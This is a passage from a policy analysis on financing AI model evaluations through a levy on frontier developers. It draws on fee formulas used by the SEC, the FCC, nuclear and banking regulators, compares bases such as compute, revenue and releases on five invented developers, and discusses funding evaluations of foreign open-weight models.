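The formula recovers the $42.3 million a year late, and the evaluators have to pay their staff in the meantime. A $45 million reserve would cover the gap. The fund could then rebuild it over three years, at $14.1 million a year:

| Year | Cost | Base | Rate without a reserve | Rate with a reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $126m | $90bn | 0.093% | 0.093% |
| 2 | $126m | $120bn | 0.140% | 0.117% |
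| 3 | $126m | $120bn | 0.105% | 0.117% |
| 4 | $126m | $120bn | 0.105% | 0.117% |
| 5 | $126m | $120bn | 0.105% | 0.105% |

When the reserve pays for a shortfall, the formula should count only the money going back into the reserve. Counting the shortfall as well would charge developers twice.

Rebuilding slowly would leave the fund with only $2.7 million at the start of the second year. The reserve also needs an initial $45 million. Collecting it all in the first year would raise the rate to 0.138 percent, almost as high as the spike the reserve is supposed to prevent. A government loan, repaid by the fund over several years, would be easier on developers.

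The reserve in this example is large, since covering the whole $42.3 million takes about 24 weeks' worth of operating costs. The reserve for US drug fees covers roughly 10 to 14 weeks, which would be $18 million to $25 million on a $93 million budget. A fund could manage with a smaller reserve if it corrected its bills more than once a year.

### An annual reset that comes too late

The SEC's transaction charge, known as the Section 31 fee, now follows this formula:

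rate = (annual appropriation − fees already collected) ÷ forecast sales for the rest of the year

The appropriation is the amount Congress allows the agency to spend. Exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body pay the fee, and brokers usually pass it on to investors.

The formula's weakness is timing. A new rate can't start until 60 days after Congress passes the appropriation, and the old rate continues until then. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation counts only four occasions in about four decades when Congress finished before the fiscal year began. The results have been erratic:

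| Period | Fee per $1 million of sales |
|---|---|
| Until May 21, 2024 | $8.00 |
| May 22, 2024 to May 13, 2025 | $27.80 |
| May 14, 2025 to April 3, 2026 | $0.00 |
| From April 4, 2026 | $20.60 |

The $8.00 rate was too low for fiscal 2024, so the SEC set $27.80 to catch up in the few months that remained. Congress was then late with the 2025 appropriation, and the catch-up rate stayed in force for almost a year. The SEC's *Order Making Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Adjustments to Transaction Fee Rates* (2025) estimated that the agency would collect $3.52 billion before it could change the rate, against an appropriation of $2.19 billion. The formula gave a rate of minus $23.40, but the law doesn't provide for a negative fee, so the SEC charged nothing.

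The SEC's *Order Making Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Adjustments to Transaction Fee Rates* (2026) had to set a rate that would raise the entire $2.149 billion appropriation from sales between April 4 and the end of August, because the agency had collected nothing since the previous September. Steady rates of about $11.90 in 2025 and $8.40 in 2026 would have paid for the same budgets, based on dividing each appropriation by the forecast sales for the whole year.

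The $1.33 billion surplus from 2025 also did not reduce the 2026 fee, because the formula starts again from each new appropriation. If the formula had subtracted the surplus, the rate starting in April would have been about $7.80. A clause in the statute used to lower later rates when bad forecasts produced windfalls, but Congress removed it in 2010. An AI levy law should explicitly require surpluses to be carried forward.

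The same thing could easily happen again. The SEC (2026) will keep charging $20.60 until 60 days after Congress passes the fiscal 2027 appropriation. At the trading volumes in its own forecast, that rate raises a full year's budget in about five months.

The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation would have the SEC calculate a provisional rate from its budget request at the start of each year, adjust it once Congress decides on the budget, and make smaller corrections after that, perhaps quarterly. This seems right, and it would need only modest changes to the law. The SEC already sets the fee for registering new securities to meet a yearly target. The fee for fiscal 2027 is $87 per million dollars. The SEC published the fiscal 2026 fee in August 2025, before the fiscal year began.

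### A base that shrinks

The Universal Service Fund subsidizes telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and health centers in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) pays for it by charging telecommunications companies a percentage of their interstate and international revenue. It recalculates the percentage, called the contribution factor, every quarter:

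factor = amount to raise ÷ ((forecast revenue − amount to raise) × 0.99)

The FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026) projects costs of $2,086 million for the fund's programs and $66 million for administration. Corrections from earlier periods reduced the total by $149 million, leaving $2,003 million to raise. Companies' forecast revenue was $7,222 million. The FCC subtracts the amount to raise from this revenue because companies pass the charge on to customers and would otherwise be charged on the money they collect to pay it. It then takes 1 percent off the remainder to allow for unpaid bills. Dividing the $2,003 million by what is left gives a rate of 38.8 percent.

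That was a record, and the factor would have been about 42 percent if the FCC hadn't used $125 million of unspent money to reduce the total. It reached 42 percent the next quarter anyway (Neenan (2026), in *USF Contribution Factor to Hit 42 Percent in Q4*), and it will rise to 48.3 percent at the start of 2027 (Neenan (2026), in *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*).

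Rising costs explain little of the long-term increase in the Universal Service Fund's contribution factor. The factor was 17.9 percent in the spring of 2016, and the fund's yearly payments have been fairly stable since then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund Contribution Base* (2026). But companies report less and less revenue from voice calls, which counts toward the contribution base, and more from services whose revenue doesn't. A decline in the base raises the factor by a larger percentage. The USAC's *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Quarterly Contribution Base* (2026) put forecast revenue for the fourth quarter at $6,910 million, down 4.3 percent. Raising the same $2,003 million from that base would have required a factor of about 41 percent, 6 percent higher than before.

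The charge can match the fund's costs every quarter even while its base is shrinking seriously. Recalculating the rate hides the problem for a long time because the money keeps coming in. A bill in Congress would extend the charge to broadband companies and to online companies that account for at least 3 percent of US internet traffic and have at least $5 billion of US revenue (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Preserves Federal Universal Service Program* (2025)). An AI levy's base could also shrink if the levy applied to training compute while developers moved to other methods, or to direct sales of models while they moved to advertising. The law could require a review of the base whenever the rate rises by, say, half over two years without a similar rise in costs.

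The fund has a good rule for correcting individual companies' bills, called a true-up. Companies pay each quarter on forecast revenue and report their actual revenue the following April. A company that forecast too much gets a refund at the average of the year's two lowest contribution factors, while one that forecast too little pays the difference at the average of the two highest. USAC's *Contribution Factors* page lists 37.6, 37.0 and 38.8 percent for the first three quarters of 2026, and the fourth was 42 percent. For a $10 million error, a company that understated its revenue would owe about $4.04 million and one that overstated it would get back about $3.73 million, before the adjustment for charges passed on to customers. An accurate forecast is therefore usually the cheapest. An AI levy could use a similar rule for provisional revenue figures, though it would also penalize honest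 mistakes by developers whose sales are growing unpredictably.

The Supreme Court upheld the fund's basic structure in 2025, but in October 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out the factor for the last quarter of 2025 (*Consumers’ Research v. Federal Communications Commission*, 2026). The FCC had relied on figures from the Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), a nonprofit it created in 1997 to run the fund, and the court held that Congress had never authorized the FCC to create USAC. The decision directly affects only that quarter's factor, but Lide and Stokes (2026) point out in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC* that its reasoning undermines USAC itself, which has run the fund for almost 30 years. A law creating the separate fund administrator that Kalkar and colleagues propose should therefore authorize it by name.

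### Hourly fees and fees based on actual cost

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from some activities that the law excludes. It bills by the hour for work on a particular company's behalf, such as reviewing a licence application or inspecting a plant. The hourly rate was a little over $300 in fiscal 2025. An annual fee covers the rest:

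annual fee = (budget for a class of licensees − expected hourly fees from that class) ÷ number of licensees

In recent years, owners have paid more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor. Each owner's bill rises with the attention the reactor needs, while the annual fee keeps the regulator running.

Charging developers the actual cost of evaluations and update checks would have prevented most of the shortfall in the AI example. The levy would have had to raise only the $60 million of fixed costs, at a rate of 0.06 percent. Revenue 10 percent below forecast would then have left a gap of $6 million instead of $42.3 million, because the developers that released the extra models would already have paid $33 million.

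An evaluator that bills by the hour has little reason to finish quickly, and developers could dispute the hours. A developer may also hesitate to tell evaluators about a possible problem if the conversation costs money. Under the nuclear regulator's annual fees, when one reactor closes, the others have to cover its share. In response, a 2019 law limited a reactor's annual fee, as far as practicable, to its 2015 level plus inflation.

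The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, avoids forecasting altogether. It used to charge banks in advance on the basis of estimated costs and carry any difference into the next year. Since the 2020 fee year, it has waited until the year is over and divided up what it actually spent. It splits a tenth of the cost for each group of banks more or less equally, and divides the other nine-tenths according to each bank's assets and its exposure to risk, with equal weight on each:

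variable fee = 90% × cost × (share of assets + share of risk exposure) ÷ 2

If the cost were €600 million, a bank with 4 percent of the group's assets and 6 percent of its risk exposure would owe a variable fee of €27 million.

The European Central Bank bills banks for its supervisory costs once the amount is known, so there is no shortfall to carry forward. It can wait for payment because it has other funds, but an AI evaluation fund might not. Charging afterward would require a loan or grant to cover at least a year's spending, and the fund would lose the protection of being paid in advance. Billing for actual costs also doesn't restrain spending. The bank's supervisory costs have more than doubled since it began supervising banks in late 2014, partly because its responsibilities have grown.

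### Corrections during the year and caps on increases

The Section 31 law provides for a mid-year rate change. By March 1, the SEC has to compare the first five months of trading with its forecast for the year. If the forecast looks wrong by 10 percent or more, a new rate takes effect on April 1. The SEC (2008) raised its estimate of that year's sales from $78.7 trillion to $98.7 trillion, so without a change it would have collected about 25 percent too much. This adjustment doesn't work when the appropriation is late, because the old rate then stays in force whatever happens to trading.

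A mid-year correction can also make the rate less stable if it is too large. Suppose the collector in the two-year example notices the problem after six months, when it has raised $41.9 million and the evaluators have spent $63 million. To cover the full year's costs by the end of the year, it would have to charge 0.187 percent for the second half, double the original rate. If the law then left that rate in force for a full year, as happened with Section 31, the levy would raise $224 million from the $120 billion base.

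It would be better to raise the rate only to 0.140 percent, which would pay for current work, and recover the first half's $21.2 million shortfall over the following year, when the rate would be 0.123 percent. A rate correction that recovers a past shortfall should also have an end date, so that it doesn't continue after the shortfall is recovered if the next budget is late.

Legislators may want to cap yearly increases to protect developers from sudden bills. With a cap of 25 percent, the second year's rate in the original example could be no higher than 0.116 percent. That rate would raise $139.5 million of the $168.3 million needed, and the fund would collect the other $28.8 million in the third year, when the rate would be 0.129 percent. The cap spreads out the increase, but the fund needs a reserve or a line of credit to cover the shortfall in the meantime, or evaluators will have to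 cut their work. Even if costs didn't rise, a fall in developers' revenue could push the needed rate above what the cap allows.

### New and departing payers

Carrying a shortfall forward can charge the wrong companies. Suppose a developer with $20 billion of revenue joins in the second year and accounts for a sixth of the $120 billion base. Its $28 million bill would include about $7 million for work that evaluators did on other companies' models before it joined.

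Departures create the opposite problem. A developer with $30 billion of the first year's $90 billion would owe a third of that year's shortfall, or $14.1 million. If it left before the next bill, the other developers would have to pay its share.

The fund should divide each year's shortfall or surplus among that year's payers in proportion to their actual revenue for that year. A developer that stopped training frontier models would get a final bill or refund. When the European Central Bank supervises a bank for only part of a year, it charges for the number of full months, and an AI levy could do the same for newcomers. These adjustments help little if a departing developer is bankrupt, so the fund should collect each quarter's charge in advance. The FCC can allow 1 percent for unpaid bills because it has more than 3,000 contributors, but an AI levy would have only a handful, so a similar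 allowance might not cover even one default.

### Keeping spending under control

If next year's rate automatically makes up for every overrun, evaluators have less reason to control costs, because developers pay for the overspending. Review of the projected costs can also be light, as it is for the Universal Service Fund. The fund's administrator projects costs and revenue, and if the FCC takes no action within 14 days of announcing the resulting contribution factor, the projections and the factor count as approved.

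Congress has more control over the SEC because it sets the spending limit separately from the fee. When the rate fell to zero, the SEC (2025) explained that the change didn't directly affect its available funding, and the $1.33 billion surplus didn't raise its spending limit either. The drawback is that the SEC's budget depends on Congress and is usually late. The 2019 law also limits the share of the nuclear regulator's budget request that can go to overhead. Kalkar and colleagues want the evaluation fund to have an independent audit each year with published results, in addition to a public body that would approve its budget.

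It would also help to treat overruns differently depending on their cause. The evaluators did not cause the $9.3 million loss from weak revenue, so the next rate should recover it automatically. The fund could also automatically recover the $33 million of extra work if the budget body had approved the cost model's unit costs in advance. But if the 24 full evaluations had cost $2.5 million each instead of $2 million, the evaluators would have to justify the additional $12 million.

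This check has to be quick. A model that shows signs of a dangerous ability may well need more than $2 million of testing, and evaluators shouldn't have to stop while accountants review the spending. The reserve could pay first, and the review could follow. Developers should be able to comment on unit costs but not negotiate them, as with the levy's rates.

### A cycle for AI evaluation

If five developers each release a model about every two months, evaluators may face seven or eight new models in a quarter. A quarterly forecast is much easier than an annual one, because a developer usually knows what it plans to release in the next three months.

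Quarterly billing would also reduce the reserve needed. In the two-year example, the evaluators spend $31.5 million a quarter instead of the $23.25 million they planned. The fund falls $8.25 million short in the first quarter, and probably again in the second, because the second quarter's bills go out before the first quarter's costs are final. From the third quarter, the bills reflect the higher spending. The total gap is $16.5 million, or about nine weeks of the original budget, compared with $42.3 million under an annual cycle. The fund could recover about $4.1 million of it in each of the next four quarters.

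Because so few developers would pay the levy, the collector doesn't need to forecast their revenue. It can divide each quarter's budget among them in proportion to their actual revenue in the previous quarter, and correct the shares once a year. The FCC's system needs forecasts from thousands of companies, but a handful of frontier developers could report their latest quarter within weeks, and publicly traded ones have to do so anyway.

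Monthly bills would shrink the gap between proceeds and costs further than quarterly bills, but they would add a lot of paperwork, and a thorough evaluation can last four months. A reasonable rule would change the quarterly budget only if expected costs moved by 10 percent or more, and would use the reserve to cover smaller changes.

Frequent rate changes would give developers more decisions to challenge in court. Section 31 avoids this by exempting the SEC's new rates from judicial review and the usual public comment process. That would go too far for a new levy with an untested method. If a formal regulation set the method, as the EU's General Court required for platform fees, developers could challenge it once, and the collector could then update the numbers each quarter without reopening the method to challenge.

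Even on a quarterly cycle, funding changes faster than evaluators can hire. If five major models arrive within two months, extra funds in the following quarter won't provide experienced testers in time to evaluate them. The annual budget should therefore pay for enough permanent staff to handle a busy quarter, and they could build new tests when few models are released.

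## Who would pay what under each base?

The choice of base can change a developer's bill more than twentyfold, even if the budget and the evaluators' work stay the same. In the comparison below, a small lab pays $0.8 million of a $93 million budget if the levy is based on training compute, and $18.6 million if it is flat. The most defensible levy splits fixed costs by revenue and charges each developer the direct cost of evaluating its own releases. No base raises money from developers outside the collector's reach, so governments should probably pay to evaluate those developers' models.

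### Five developers, one budget

The five developers are invented, and all of them are covered by the levy.

| Developer | Training compute (10^26 FLOP) | Compute spending | Attributable revenue | Full releases | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab renting its compute | 40 | $40bn | $50bn | 3 | 10 |
| Conglomerate with its own data centers | 40 | $30bn | $30bn | 4 | 10 |
| Open-weight developer | 15 | $10bn | $1bn | 2 | 3 |
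| Small lab that distills | 1 | $2bn | $4bn | 2 | 6 |
| New entrant with a large cluster | 24 | $18bn | $15bn | 1 | 1 |

The release base starts from the unit costs in the cost model, which are $2 million for a full release and $0.3 million for an update. Charging those amounts would raise only $33 million, so the collector multiplies them by 2.82 to recover the whole budget. Developers then pay $5.64 million per full release and $0.85 million per update. The rates for the other bases are $7,750 per 10^24 FLOP, 0.093 percent of compute spending, and 0.093 percent of revenue. The last two rates are equal because compute spending and revenue each total $100 billion.

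The next table gives the bills in millions of dollars. The last column is the direct cost of evaluating each developer's models, before any share of fixed costs.

| Developer | Training compute | Compute spending | Revenue | Releases | Flat | Direct cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting lab | 31.0 | 37.2 | 46.5 | 25.4 | 18.6 | 9.0 |
| Conglomerate | 31.0 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 31.0 | 18.6 | 11.0 |
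| Open-weight developer | 11.6 | 9.3 | 0.9 | 13.8 | 18.6 | 4.9 |
| Small lab | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 5.8 |
| Entrant | 18.6 | 16.7 | 14.0 | 6.5 | 18.6 | 2.3 |

The renting lab and the conglomerate train with the same amount of compute, so they would pay the same under a compute levy. Under a spending levy, the renting lab would pay more because it rents compute at market prices, while the conglomerate uses its own chips at lower cost. The renting lab would pay far more under a revenue levy because it earns half of the group's total revenue.

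The open-weight developer uses an eighth of the training compute but earns only 1 percent of the revenue, because other companies run its models. Its $0.9 million bill under a revenue levy wouldn't pay for even one of its two full evaluations. A compute levy would undercharge the small lab. It learns from other models instead of doing huge training runs of its own, so it uses less than 1 percent of the compute but creates almost 18 percent of the direct evaluation work.

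The entrant has a fifth of the compute and one release. Under a release levy it would pay the least of the five, which may be too little. A developer with a cluster that size and only one public model could be using other models internally, and those might need testing too.

Only the release and flat charges cover every developer's direct costs, but they are the hardest on firms with little revenue. The flat charge takes 1.9 percent of the open-weight developer's revenue and 0.04 percent of the renting lab's.

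In a public consultation, each developer would probably argue for the levy that suits it best. The small lab would prefer a compute levy, the open-weight developer a revenue levy, and the entrant a release levy. The two largest developers would both do best under a flat charge.

### Three shocks

The table shows how three separate changes would affect each bill, in millions of dollars. In the first, the small lab doubles its full releases from two to four, which adds $4 million to the cost of evaluation. In the second, the conglomerate reassigns half its AI revenue to other products, which leaves the cost of evaluation unchanged. In the third, the entrant leaves, which saves the evaluators only the $2.3 million they would have spent on its models. In each case, the budget changes by the same amount as the cost of evaluation.

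| Shock | Base | Renting lab | Conglomerate | Open-weight | Small lab | Entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lab doubles releases | Training compute | +1.3 | +1.3 | +0.5 | +0.03 | +0.8 |
| | Compute spending | +1.6 | +1.2 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| | Revenue | +2.0 | +1.2 | +0.04 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| | Releases | −1.8 | −2.2 | −1.0 | +9.3 | −0.5 |
| | Flat | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
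| Conglomerate reassigns revenue | Revenue | +8.2 | −11.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.5 |
| Entrant leaves | Training compute | +6.8 | +6.8 | +2.5 | +0.2 | left |
| | Compute spending | +7.0 | +5.3 | +1.8 | +0.4 | left |
| | Revenue | +6.9 | +4.1 | +0.1 | +0.5 | left |
| | Releases | +1.2 | +1.5 | +0.7 | +0.8 | left |
| | Flat | +4.1 | +4.1 | +4.1 | +4.1 | left |

Under a compute levy, the small lab pays about $33,000 of the $4 million in extra work it causes. Under a release levy, it pays $9.3 million, more than twice the cost of that work, and everyone else's bill falls, because the charge for each release also covers a share of the fixed costs, which haven't changed.

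The conglomerate's reassignment affects only the revenue levy. It saves the conglomerate $11.5 million a year, enough to cover substantial legal and accounting fees for defending the new split. The renting lab pays about 71 percent of the difference because it has the most revenue of the other developers.

When the entrant leaves, the other four have to cover $16.3 million under a compute levy or a flat charge, but only $4.2 million under a release levy. The entrant had been paying mostly for fixed costs, which the evaluators still have.

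But if the entrant gave up and the renting lab took over its cluster at the same price, the renting lab's compute spending would be $58 billion out of an unchanged $100 billion. Under a spending levy, that lab would owe $52.6 million, and the other three would pay slightly less than before. The levy's base would stay the same, but more than half the money would come from one company.

### Two mixed designs

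The first mixture separates the two kinds of cost. Developers share the $60 million of fixed costs by revenue, and each pays the direct cost of its own releases and updates without any scaling:

bill = $60 million × share of revenue + $2 million × releases + $0.3 million × updates

The second averages each developer's shares under two bases. Here they are compute spending and revenue:

bill = $93 million × (share of compute spending + share of revenue) ÷ 2

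| Developer | Fixed costs by revenue, direct costs by release | Average of spending and revenue shares |
|---|---|---|
| Renting lab | $39.0m | $41.9m |
| Conglomerate | $29.0m | $27.9m |
| Open-weight developer | $5.5m | $5.1m |
| Small lab | $8.2m | $2.8m |
| Entrant | $11.3m | $15.3m |

In the first design, every developer at least covers its direct costs. If the small lab doubles its releases, its bill rises by exactly $4 million and no other developer's bill changes. In the second, the lab pays only $120,000 of the extra cost. The average falls between two numbers that don't measure the evaluators' work.

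When the conglomerate reassigns its revenue, it saves $7.4 million under the first design and $5.7 million under the second, compared with $11.5 million under a pure revenue levy. When the entrant leaves, the others pay $9 million more under the first design and $13 million more under the second. The average raises their payments by more than revenue alone would, because the entrant had a larger share of the spending than of the revenue.

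The first design is still hard on the open-weight developer, whose $5.5 million is 0.55 percent of its revenue. A cap would help, but someone else would have to pay the difference. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023), which sets the EU's platform fees, companies still below their caps pay whatever a capped company doesn't, in proportion to their users and the time their services were on the list. If that pushes another company over its cap, the Commission repeats the step until nothing is left to share out.

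With a cap of 0.2 percent of revenue, the open-weight developer would pay $2 million and the small lab $8 million. The other three would cover the $3.7 million shortfall. If they split it in proportion to revenue, the renting lab would pay about $1.9 million of it. Shifting the shortfall to them seems a reasonable way to keep a small developer's bill manageable.

### Gaming two bases at once

Averaging halves what a developer gains by misreporting one of the two figures, but not the work involved. The conglomerate would still have to rewrite internal contracts and defend the new split to an auditor. Some schemes that are worth that effort for $11.5 million won't be worth it for $5.7 million.

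The collector can also check the first figure against the second. Before the reassignment, the conglomerate earned $1 of AI revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. Afterward it reports 50 cents. Such a sudden drop, with no visible change in the business, would be a good reason to audit.

This assumes that the developer can't use the same argument to lower both figures, but a conglomerate might well be able to. If it claims that half its AI revenue belongs to search, it can claim that half its AI computing does too. A collector that accepted both claims would cut the bill to $16.4 million, the same amount the conglomerate would owe after the reassignment under a levy based on revenue alone. The ratio of revenue to spending would also look normal again.

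It is therefore better to combine figures that depend on different facts. Revenue and releases are a good pair, because moving revenue to another product doesn't change how many models a lab has released, and calling a new model an update doesn't change what customers paid. If the renting lab passed off one release as an update, it would save $3.7 million under the pure release levy and $1.7 million under the first mixture.

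No one appears to have studied how firms respond to an average of two bases. The nearest evidence is probably from Pakistan, where evasion fell under a turnover tax. But companies there paid the higher of two taxes, which is a stronger safeguard than an average.

Averaging spending and revenue makes the levy more complex, because it means checking two figures for each of the five developers instead of one, and someone has to choose the weights. If revenue counted for 75 percent instead of 50, the renting lab would pay $2.3 million more and the open-weight developer $2.1 million less, so developers would lobby over the weights as well as the definitions. The EU's platform fee depends mainly on one contested figure, the number of users, and even that has led to repeated litigation. A formal regulation should set the weights too, to avoid a challenge like the one the General Court upheld.

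The first mixture adds less work than it seems to. Evaluators have to record which models they tested anyway, and the split between fixed and direct costs comes from their accounts, so nobody has to negotiate a weight.

### How other regulators weight their measures

Several financial regulators already combine measures, and they choose the weights in quite different ways.

The European Central Bank (ECB) expects to recover €677 million from the largest banks for 2026, according to its *How is the annual supervisory fee calculated?*. It splits a tenth of this evenly among the 113 payers, which sets a minimum of about €600,000 each, and bases the rest on assets and risk exposure, weighted equally. Banks with assets of €10 billion or less pay half the usual minimum.

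If the five AI developers shared a tenth of the fixed costs equally, each would pay $1.2 million before any charge based on revenue. This would serve as the minimum charge that a revenue levy needs for labs with no sales.

The ECB also keeps its two-measure fee fairly simple. It used to collect both figures separately but decided to stop doing so for most banks because it already had the numbers from their regular reports (ECB 2019). The ECB's *Fee factors* explains that banks get 15 working days to comment on the figures or correct them. Once the ECB has used a figure to calculate a fee, it doesn't recalculate the fee if the data later change. An AI levy couldn't rely on regular reports immediately, since developers don't yet file them on their computing, but it could adopt the deadline for corrections.

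The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) charges insurers on both premiums and liabilities. Its *Regulatory fees and levies* (2017) proposed keeping weights of 90 percent on premiums and 10 percent on liabilities for general insurers, whose policies mostly renew each year. For life insurers, whose policies last much longer, it proposed moving from 75 and 25 percent to equal weights. It warned that this would significantly change some life insurers' fees.

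The FCA gives general insurers' liabilities a small weight so that a company that has stopped selling policies keeps paying. Such a company has no premiums, but it can still harm its existing customers. An AI developer can be in much the same position if it has stopped selling models but people still run the ones it released. A levy based only on revenue would miss that developer, while a small charge on its models still in use would keep it paying.

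The 90 to 10 split was still in use years later. Financial Planning Today's *FCA confirms annual funding requirement rise of 10.7%* lists £30.8 million from general insurers' premiums and £3.4 million from their liabilities. A 2015 version of the UK's levy for compensating customers of failed general insurers used similar measures but weighted them 75 to 25, according to *Methodology for Calculation of a Participant Firm’s Levy Share* from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers' finances. The two levies pay for different things, so different weights may be right, but the measures themselves don't determine what the weights should be.

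Australia's financial regulator, APRA, gets its weights from staff time records. Its *Cost recovery implementation statement 2026* (2026) estimates that staff spend 56 percent of their time supervising particular institutions and 44 percent on work for the whole system, such as writing standards. APRA uses a four-year average so that one unusual year doesn't change the bills much.

Both parts of APRA's levy are percentages of assets, but the supervision charge has a minimum and a maximum. A bank with A$100 billion of assets pays about A$2.8 million, and one with A$800 billion pays about A$14.5 million. The larger bank pays only 5.2 times as much on eight times the assets because its supervision charge is capped at A$8.5 million. APRA has raised the minimums over the years because its time records showed that small institutions were generally paying less than it cost to supervise them.

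APRA bills directly for some work. Banks that want to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold pay for APRA's staff time. In 2025–26, the four largest banks each paid A$716,000 for this, and a bank still going through approval paid A$76,000.

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, comes closest to the first mixture. Its main levy of £86 million for 2026/27 covers most of its fixed costs, while case fees cover the casework (FCA (2026)). The standard fee is £680, and firms get a £2,000 discount each year, so a firm with one or two complaints pays no case fees. The levy is about a third of the ombudsman's £268.3 million budget. In the AI example, the fixed part is nearly two-thirds of the total, so the choice of base for the fixed costs matters more.

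The ombudsman's levy rose from £70 million the year before, and a trade body objected that complaints about its members were falling. The FCA replied that the increase would pay for reserves and reforms, not complaint handling. AI developers would probably raise a similar objection after a year with few releases, and the evaluators would need accounts good enough to answer it.

### Developers that a collector can't bill

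Some models need testing even though their developers will never pay a levy. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai had published in June. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier.

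CAISI, the US government's evaluation center, also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3. It placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier and found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for hacking ability and planned to test Kimi K3 once its weights were public. Taxpayers fund both organizations.

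Evaluators can test a downloaded model on their own computers without permission. They usually can't question the developer's staff or inspect its training records, though, so the evaluation is less thorough and may cost less than $2 million. At the full $2 million each, three evaluations a year would cost $6 million.

**Charging the other developers.** The five developers could cover that $6 million if their bills rose by about 6.5 percent. British consumer credit offers a good precedent. Authorised lenders and other credit firms pay a levy of £8.88 million to fund action against illegal lenders, who don't pay it. A specific section of the UK's financial services law authorises the levy, and an AI law would need an equally clear clause.

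The comparison is imperfect because legal lenders benefit when the authorities shut down illegal competitors, but an evaluation doesn't remove a foreign model from the market and may even advertise it. American developers could fairly complain that they were paying to test a rival that paid nothing. They would also benefit from findings that made the rival look dangerous, which is another reason to give payers no say in choosing evaluators.

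Some of this cross-subsidy already exists under a revenue levy. Suppose the open-weight developer in the example were foreign and ignored its bill, while the evaluators kept testing its models. The other developers would have to pay another $18.6 million under a flat charge, $13.8 million under a release levy and $5.5 million under the first mixture. Under a revenue levy they would pay only $0.9 million more, because they were already paying for nearly all the work.

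**Charging hosts or distributors.** A cloud company that sells access to Kimi K3 is much easier to reach than Moonshot. The collector could apply the ordinary revenue rate to the host's earnings from the model, but this would raise very little. At 0.093 percent, hosts would need to earn about $2.15 billion from a single model to pay for a $2 million evaluation.

If a host earned $5 million a year from the model, charging it the full $2 million cost of evaluation would take 40 percent of that, and the host would probably stop offering the model. Anyone who had downloaded the weights would still have them, but evaluators would lose their funding, and there might be one fewer company able to watch for misuse. Sites that distribute weights for free have no revenue from the model to charge.

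New York's law does not settle whether a host is liable. The New York State Senate text penalizes "any person" who deploys or operates a large frontier model in the state without a current disclosure on file, which could arguably include a host. But the assessments fall only on large frontier developers, and the section never mentions hosts. A levy law should state explicitly whether a host is liable. It should also treat a company that substantially retrains a foreign model as a developer, since that company controls the new version and can supply records about it.

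**Public money** fits the purpose best, because the public benefits from knowing what a freely available model can do and no payer has a stake in the result. But getting enough of it reliably is difficult. Three full evaluations would use 60 percent of CAISI's $10 million budget, and the halt on its publications shows that a government can also stop the public from seeing the results.

A levy could reduce the public money needed to test foreign models, because developers would already have paid for the shared tests and secure facilities as part of the fixed costs. The government would need to pay only the direct cost of running those tests. If the government's money ran out, the levy's reserve could cover an urgent evaluation, and the government would repay it later. That would prevent a late budget from leaving a dangerous model untested, without making domestic developers permanently pay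 for their competitors' evaluations.
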